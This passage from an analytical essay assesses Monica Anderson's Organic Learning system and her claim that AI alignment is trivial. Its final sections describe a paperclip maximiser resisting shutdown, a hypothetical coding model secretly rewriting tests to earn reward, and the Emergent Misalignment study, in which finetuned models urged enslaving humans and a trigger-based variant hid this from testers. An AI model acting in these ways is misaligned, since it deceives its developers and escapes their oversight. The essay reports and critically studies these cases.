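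In her biography, Anderson names Neural Darwinism as her method but doesn't explain what varies in Organic Learning or what decides which units survive. The name of her largest computer may be a clue. It is called "oliver" after Oliver Selfridge, whom she calls the first AI epistemologist. In 1959 Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, a pattern recogniser made of simple "demons" that each detect one feature and respond more strongly the better it matches. The system would drop demons that contributed little and make new ones by altering or combining the successful ones. Although this is a guess, Organic Learning sounds closer to Pandemonium than to Edelman's brain theory.

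Other researchers have published designs that avoid backpropagation. Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, built networks by constructing concepts instead of optimising weights. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025) simulated a brain-like system from six basic principles of neuroscience, including Hebbian plasticity, by which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends fire together. Their system learned from scratch what words meant and which were nouns or verbs. It is a small demonstration, far less capable than a commercial language model. But its principles and equations are public, so others can rebuild it to check the result, which Anderson's secrecy prevents them from doing with her system.

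### Characters, memory and syntax

Most large language models read tokens, which are common chunks of text. A tokeniser might cut "unbreakable" into "un", "break" and "able", so the model receives three numbers instead of eleven letters. Someone has to set the list of chunks before training. Organic Learning avoids this step, in keeping with Anderson's wish to supply as little as possible in advance, and should handle unfamiliar scripts better.

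Reading characters instead of tokens makes the input longer. English has about four characters to a token, and a standard language model compares every position with every other, so four times as many positions means sixteen times as many comparisons. This problem can be overcome. In 2024, researchers at Meta built a model that reads raw bytes and matched a token-based model of similar size. Both Anderson's system and neural networks can therefore be designed to read characters.

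The system's design determines the hardware it needs. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of identical multiplications at once, but this is of little use to a program that follows links from one small record to another. Such a program needs enough memory to hold the records. Anderson's computer, "oliver", has 1.5 terabytes of main memory, nearly nineteen times as much as each of the 80-gigabyte GPUs she compares it with. This is an advantage for someone working at home, but it matters less to a large company, which can spread one model over thousands of GPUs.

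Anderson also describes current models as "Semantics First" and her own as "Syntax First". This contrast is doubtful, because conventional models also seem to begin with surface patterns in language. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that early in training, language models' predictions resemble counts of single words, then of pairs, then of longer runs.

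### Results on a laptop

Anderson writes that Organic Learning, running on a Mac laptop, takes under five minutes to learn enough English syntax to score 100% on her own classification test. UM1 then reads almost a million characters a second, or half that on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Syntience says the training text is five megabytes, or about 800,000 English words, and promises "a useful amount of any language" from it, "under certain constraints".

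Anderson describes the test as simple and non-adversarial, meaning that nobody chose the sentences to trick the system, and says that the sentences did not come from the training text. A perfect score means that the program sorted them as she thought it should. This is evidence that the program generalises to new sentences, but a cruder program that counts keywords might also do well on an easy test. If a system makes no mistakes on *n* independent examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 10% after thirty correct answers and 0.1% after three thousand.

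Anderson's demonstration only classifies text by syntax, so it doesn't show whether the program understands meaning. It was about four years old when she wrote, in 2024 or later. She also has "Connectome Algorithms" for discovering synonyms and abstractions, but says they are "not quite working yet". Without synonyms, a filter may miss that "my car broke down" and "the automobile won't start" are about the same thing. The system can't hold a dialogue either.

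A list of units can show that two messages are alike, but generating language also requires a probability for the next token. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* defines the quantity that a language model estimates as *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Anderson's unfinished work on GPT-style prediction was meant to supply this probability. None of the post titles on Anderson's Substack, which run to May 2025, announces a working generator.

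When Anderson compares her system with others, she claims more than its results support. On Intel DevMesh she predicted that Organic Learning would replace deep learning in all language applications and said it learned 100 to 1,000 times faster. In the biography she estimates that learning syntax takes about a millionth of the time and energy needed to train a GPT model. That comparison is unfair, as she concedes, because a GPT model also learns to write essays and computer programs.

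A better comparison is fastText, a text classifier that Facebook researchers released in 2016. It learns by gradient descent, needs no GPU, and can train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor. That is several hundred times as many words per minute as Syntience reports, though the hardware differs and fastText learns from labelled examples when trained as a classifier. Speed on a cheap machine is therefore not an argument against gradient descent. According to the Futurists' summary of Anderson's 2023 appearance, she argued that small syntax models outperform large language models. That could be true of cost per message in a spam filter, but fastText is the more relevant competitor for that task.

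A fair test would give Organic Learning, fastText and a small neural language model the same training text and the same unseen examples, chosen by someone other than Anderson. It would also count all the computing resources each system uses. The BabyLM Challenge is a useful precedent. As Wilcox and colleagues (2025) describe, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears, and some models learned robust grammatical generalisations. Organic Learning's five megabytes of text are less than a hundredth of that limit. Matching the BabyLM models on grammar with so little text would be a striking result, and Anderson could demonstrate it without revealing her algorithm.

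### Smolensky's intuitive processor

Anderson's general idea has a clear predecessor in connectionism. In "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism" (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky distinguished a "conscious rule interpreter" from an "intuitive processor". The rule interpreter follows instructions that people can put into words, such as a recipe or a beginner's physics method. The intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and practised skill, and Smolensky thought no set of rules about everyday concepts could describe it completely and precisely.

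Smolensky also held that the rule interpreter runs on top of the same kind of network. To follow a rule, a person has to recall it, understand its words and see that it applies, and the intuitive processor does all three. So he had published much of the thesis that reasoning depends on intuition nineteen years before Anderson put up her website.

Anderson and Smolensky differ on what the units are. For Smolensky, a concept is a pattern of activity spread over many units, none of which means much alone. Anderson's discrete units seem to carry more meaning individually. Her system also grows its own network, which is uncommon in connectionism but has precedent. In 1990 Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published a method that starts with a minimal network and adds units one at a time during training.

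### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Also in 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks cannot explain why thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbolic AI explains this easily, because both thoughts use the same parts in the same structure, *loves*(*x*, *y*). A network of associations could learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that designers who made the two always go together would merely have built a symbol system out of neurons.

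Smolensky replied with a way to build structure from vectors. For example, John and the role of lover can both be (1, 0), while Mary and the role of loved can both be (0, 1). The method multiplies every number for a person by every number for that person's role, then adds the results for the two people. "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The same people and roles thus produce different vectors for the two thoughts, and a network can work on these vectors directly. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this shows a network *can* be systematic but doesn't explain why minds always are.

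A 2023 experiment in *Nature* changed what the dispute is about. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people and a neural network invented words. A learner might see that "dax" means a red dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, and then have to work out "zup fep" from a single example of "zup". The network had trained on many such puzzles, but the meanings were shuffled each time, so memorising them didn't help. It got about 82% right, against 81% for the people. The network still failed on a related benchmark when the answers had to be longer than any it had trained on.

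So an ordinary network can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways, at least within a limited range, without anyone programming the rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still fairly object that training produced the ability and the architecture did not guarantee it. That objection is less serious than it was in 1988, because people may also learn some of their systematicity. Behavioural data may not settle the matter, since *Exploring Abstract Pattern Representation in The Brain and Non symbolic Neural Networks* (2023) describes both rule-based and associative accounts of language as fitting the available data reasonably well.

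The objection is harder to answer for Organic Learning. A program with units for "John loves" and "loves Mary" can tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but those units do not connect John as the lover with John as the loved. To make that connection, the program would need units that represent roles, or some other form of abstraction. The Connectome Algorithms were meant to discover abstractions, but they did not yet work.

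### What deep learning's success supports

Anderson shares with connectionists the belief that understanding comes from many small learned associations and that programmers should not write them by hand. The success of deep learning strongly supports this belief. Its early successes were in recognising images, which people do without being able to explain how. LeCun (2026), one of the field's pioneers, recalls that convolutional networks, a type suited to images, took over image recognition in 2013 and were used in cars' automatic emergency brakes within a few years. Deep learning later succeeded with language too. Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that language models produce multiple embedded clauses and score over 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Newer models do far more.

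The IT History Society describes the success of deep networks as "serious support" for the idea that other deep networks, such as Anderson's, could do even better. This doesn't follow, because the successful systems use gradient descent, numerical vectors and GPUs, all of which she left out. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist, argued in Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* that the first gains in language came mainly from representing words as vectors, and less from depth. If he is right, those gains came largely from a technique that Organic Learning doesn't use.

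Deep learning shows that a machine can get from raw text to useful representations without hand-written rules, which removes one reason to dismiss Anderson's design. But because deep learning already does this, there is much less reason to want her design unless Organic Learning costs less or is easier to inspect at the same quality. Anderson writes that her syntax classifier would still have a market if ChatGPT had not changed what investors would fund.

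## How the ideas were received, and what Anderson concluded about AI risk

Anderson's ideas found a small audience, mostly outside universities and the large AI companies. A few bloggers and podcast hosts took an interest, a colleague praised her system in print, and a handful of people argued about her essays on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. None of them reported testing Organic Learning.

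### Early responses

Rob Bryanton's 2009 post on Imagining the Tenth Dimension is one of the earliest responses. Bryanton thought the world was moving away from scientific materialism (the idea that reality is only what people observe and is predictable given enough data) and towards a more holistic outlook. He saw conventional AI as materialist and Artificial Intuition as holistic. He hoped Artificial Intuition would soon help with speech recognition and correcting scanned text, and suspected it could eventually produce computers with traits of consciousness. He also told readers how to support Syntience, which was still looking for money.

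The blog promotes Bryanton's theory that the universe comes from a fifth dimension, and Anderson's website appealed to him partly because it seemed to fit that theory. He doesn't mention having used her program, so his enthusiasm isn't evidence of how well it worked.

Andrea Kuszewski gave stronger praise in *I, Robopsychologist, Part 2* (2012), the SciVortex article that contrasted Anderson's work with exhaustive search. Kuszewski was a behaviour therapist and science writer, and her byline there and in *Part 1*, published by *Discover* magazine, also lists her as a "robopsychologist at Syntience". She disclosed the connection, but her article isn't an independent assessment. She wrote that nobody had succeeded in building AI that thinks intuitively "until now" and that the program was "actually deriving the meaning from the context", but she gave no test results. More than a decade later,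 Anderson described her demonstration as handling only syntax.

Kuszewski compared the program to a child. If its learning slowed or it started making errors, a robopsychologist would find out where the process had broken down and change the lesson plan. *will artificial intelligence need a therapist, redux* (2012), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, called her idea of the job "utterly baffling" and replied that the field already had formulas and tools. For example, developers routinely keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error on them. If that error rises from 8% to 12% while the error on the training examples keeps falling, developers can tell without a robopsychologist that the model is memorising. Still, the idea of a lesson plan has held up better than the job title, since companies that build large language models now put a great deal of work into choosing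 training data. The dispute was about the robopsychologist's job and had little to do with Anderson's thesis.

### Talks and online discussion

Anderson ran her own meetings and also spoke to a group interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The event page, *Independent AGI Developers Monica Anderson and Stefan Reich Present their Works*, probably dates from around 2021. It describes machines that learn any human language from plain text with "a million times less energy" than the language models GPT-3 or BERT.

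The other speaker, Stefan Reich, took the opposite approach. His program, Gazelle, is a symbolic system that builds on Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge. Both he and Anderson worked outside universities and big technology companies. The Northwest AGI Forum later invited Anderson back for a long question session about "The Red Pill of Machine Learning" and the rest of her website, so some of the audience evidently wanted to hear more.

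Anderson's online readership seems modest. The posts listed on her Substack have between 6 and 26 likes each. She says she pitched the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2017 and has pitched nobody since. She wanted to wait until her system could generate language, which she thought would make the company worth a thousand times more.

The most critical response appears in the comments on *How to store human values on a computer*, a LessWrong post from around 2022. One participant recommended Anderson's website and said approvingly that she "embraces the mysticism". Another read her first two articles and objected that she used "understanding" the way early scientists used "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly released. Chemists could say that wood burned because it contained phlogiston, but this named the cause of burning without explaining it.

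The objection is fair if "the system understands" just means that the system gives good answers. But Anderson ties understanding to a particular task, picking out what matters in a situation, and researchers can test whether a system does that. Still, the comparison with phlogiston is hard to rebut while her algorithm remains secret.

Brief searches found no discussion of her work on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, or on the AGI mailing list, though they may have missed some. The lack of discussion doesn't refute her, since even a sympathetic researcher would have had no paper to review and no algorithm to run.

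### Other uses of "artificial intuition"

Other people have used the phrase "artificial intuition" for work unrelated to Organic Learning. In 2011 Shmuel Bar, the founder of the Israeli text-analysis company IntuView, gave a talk about "artificial intuition" technology for security and defence. Carlos Perez's 2018 book *Artificial Intuition* is about deep learning systems, which learn by gradient descent, a method Anderson avoids.

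Technology journalists use the phrase even more loosely. Johanssen and Wang, in *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI*, found articles claiming that intuition can make AI more efficient, autonomous and human. Some writers expected artificial intuition to surpass human intuition, for instance in digital games. Johanssen and Wang object that such claims neglect bias and the difficulty of explaining what a system has done. The second objection also applies to Anderson's general approach. When someone labels a success "artificial intuition", the label alone does not show that her program succeeded or that she influenced the work.

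### Paperclip maximisers

In her biography, Anderson writes that twentieth-century and twenty-first-century AI are "close to polar opposites", and that most people in the business haven't noticed. Her example is the paperclip maximiser, which she calls "old AI and now totally irrelevant".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this imaginary machine in 2003. Its only goal is to make paperclips, so it chooses the action *a* with the highest expected number of them:

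best action = the *a* that maximises *E*[*U* | *a*], where *U* = number of paperclips

Suppose one plan yields 1,000,000 paperclips, and another yields 1,000,001 but poisons a town's water. The machine picks the second plan because water doesn't appear in *U*, not because it hates the town. A powerful enough version would resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and would eventually use people as raw material.

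In Anderson's terms, *U* is a model, because a programmer reduced everything people want from a paperclip factory to one number. By contrast, a system that has learned from millions of pages of human writing has plenty of evidence that a manager who asks for more paperclips doesn't want a poisoned town.

Getting AI to do what people intend is known as alignment. The notes to her 2023 appearance on The Futurists list two of her conclusions about it: alignment is trivial, and malevolent behaviour must be intentionally programmed. The notes don't include her reasons. She made her case in a Substack post and a silent three-minute video, and returned to the subject in "AI Ethics" on 24 March 2025. Judging by her shorter statements, the argument probably runs like this:

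- The machine people fear takes literally a goal that a programmer wrote down.
- Learned systems have no such goal, and they pick up what people mean from experience.
- A learned system will therefore turn malevolent only if somebody deliberately makes it so.

She has good reason to distinguish learned systems from literal-minded ones. A chatbot asked to plan a cheap holiday doesn't tell the user to sleep outdoors to save money. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* makes a similar point: people normally use a language model without writing down an explicit goal that could go wrong. It concludes that people whose fears were based on the paperclip maximiser should now worry less about extinction. But it stops well short of calling the risk "trivial", because current systems might have hidden goals of their own and people might lose control of advanced AI for other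 reasons.

### Knowing what people want

The LessWrong commenter who brought up phlogiston also gave the standard reply to arguments like Anderson's, which is that a superintelligent machine could understand human values completely and still not care about them.

This applies to learned systems as well. A model that predicts text has to be able to continue both a nurse's advice to a patient and a poisoner's diary, and knowing what hurts people helps with both. Further training has to make it behave like the nurse. Even if Anderson is right that machines can learn to understand people, the further training can still fail.

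Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that literal-mindedness may come back. He accepts that today's language models are helpful largely because they imitate people, and notes that many researchers now mock the old stories about literal genies. But he expects future AI to depend much more on reinforcement learning, where programmers write the reward rules in code.

Suppose a programmer gives a coding model 1 point when its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Honest work passes on 60% of tasks, so it averages 0.6 points, while secretly rewriting the tests always scores 1. If the model tries this trick even occasionally, training will make it more common, although nobody told the model to cheat and it may correctly predict that the programmer would object. The programmer has again reduced good work, which is complicated, to one number, so Anderson's own warning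 about reduction applies here and undermines her optimism. The problem isn't confined to old AI, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards computed by a simple program.

### Misbehaviour that nobody programmed

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues came close to directly testing Anderson's claim about malevolence. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for coding help with code that had a security hole and didn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about harming people or AI taking power.

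The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects which questions they picked.

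The researchers' comparison models weaken one reply Anderson could make, that the researchers deliberately fed the model bad behaviour and got bad behaviour back. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did one trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests to say that the user needed it for a computer security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that harms its users" and applied it far beyond programming, including in remarks about enslaving humans that nobody had chosen.

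In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and its misaligned answers also appeared mainly with the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model thoroughly and find almost nothing wrong.

The model generalised loosely from many examples, much as Anderson says intuition does. A strictly literal logic engine trained on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code would have written insecure code and done nothing else. Anderson is right that learned systems differ in kind from the paperclip maximiser, but they bring a danger of their own, because bad training in one area can affect their behaviour in situations the trainers never considered.

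Even if alignment were easy, a system could still do harm by mistake. Anderson's design hints in *Experimental Epistemology* include "All intelligences are fallible" and a warning that detecting something new requires recognising "everything old". If these are right, a machine that controls a power station could cause a disaster by failing to notice that a situation was unfamiliar.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the kind of damage that Betley and colleagues had caused. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though his title shows that he is far from sharing Anderson's conclusion. Someone also has to notice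 such damage before it can be repaired. Anderson wants people to "home-school" AI on their own computers, where the owner would choose the lessons and might be the only person checking what the AI had learned.
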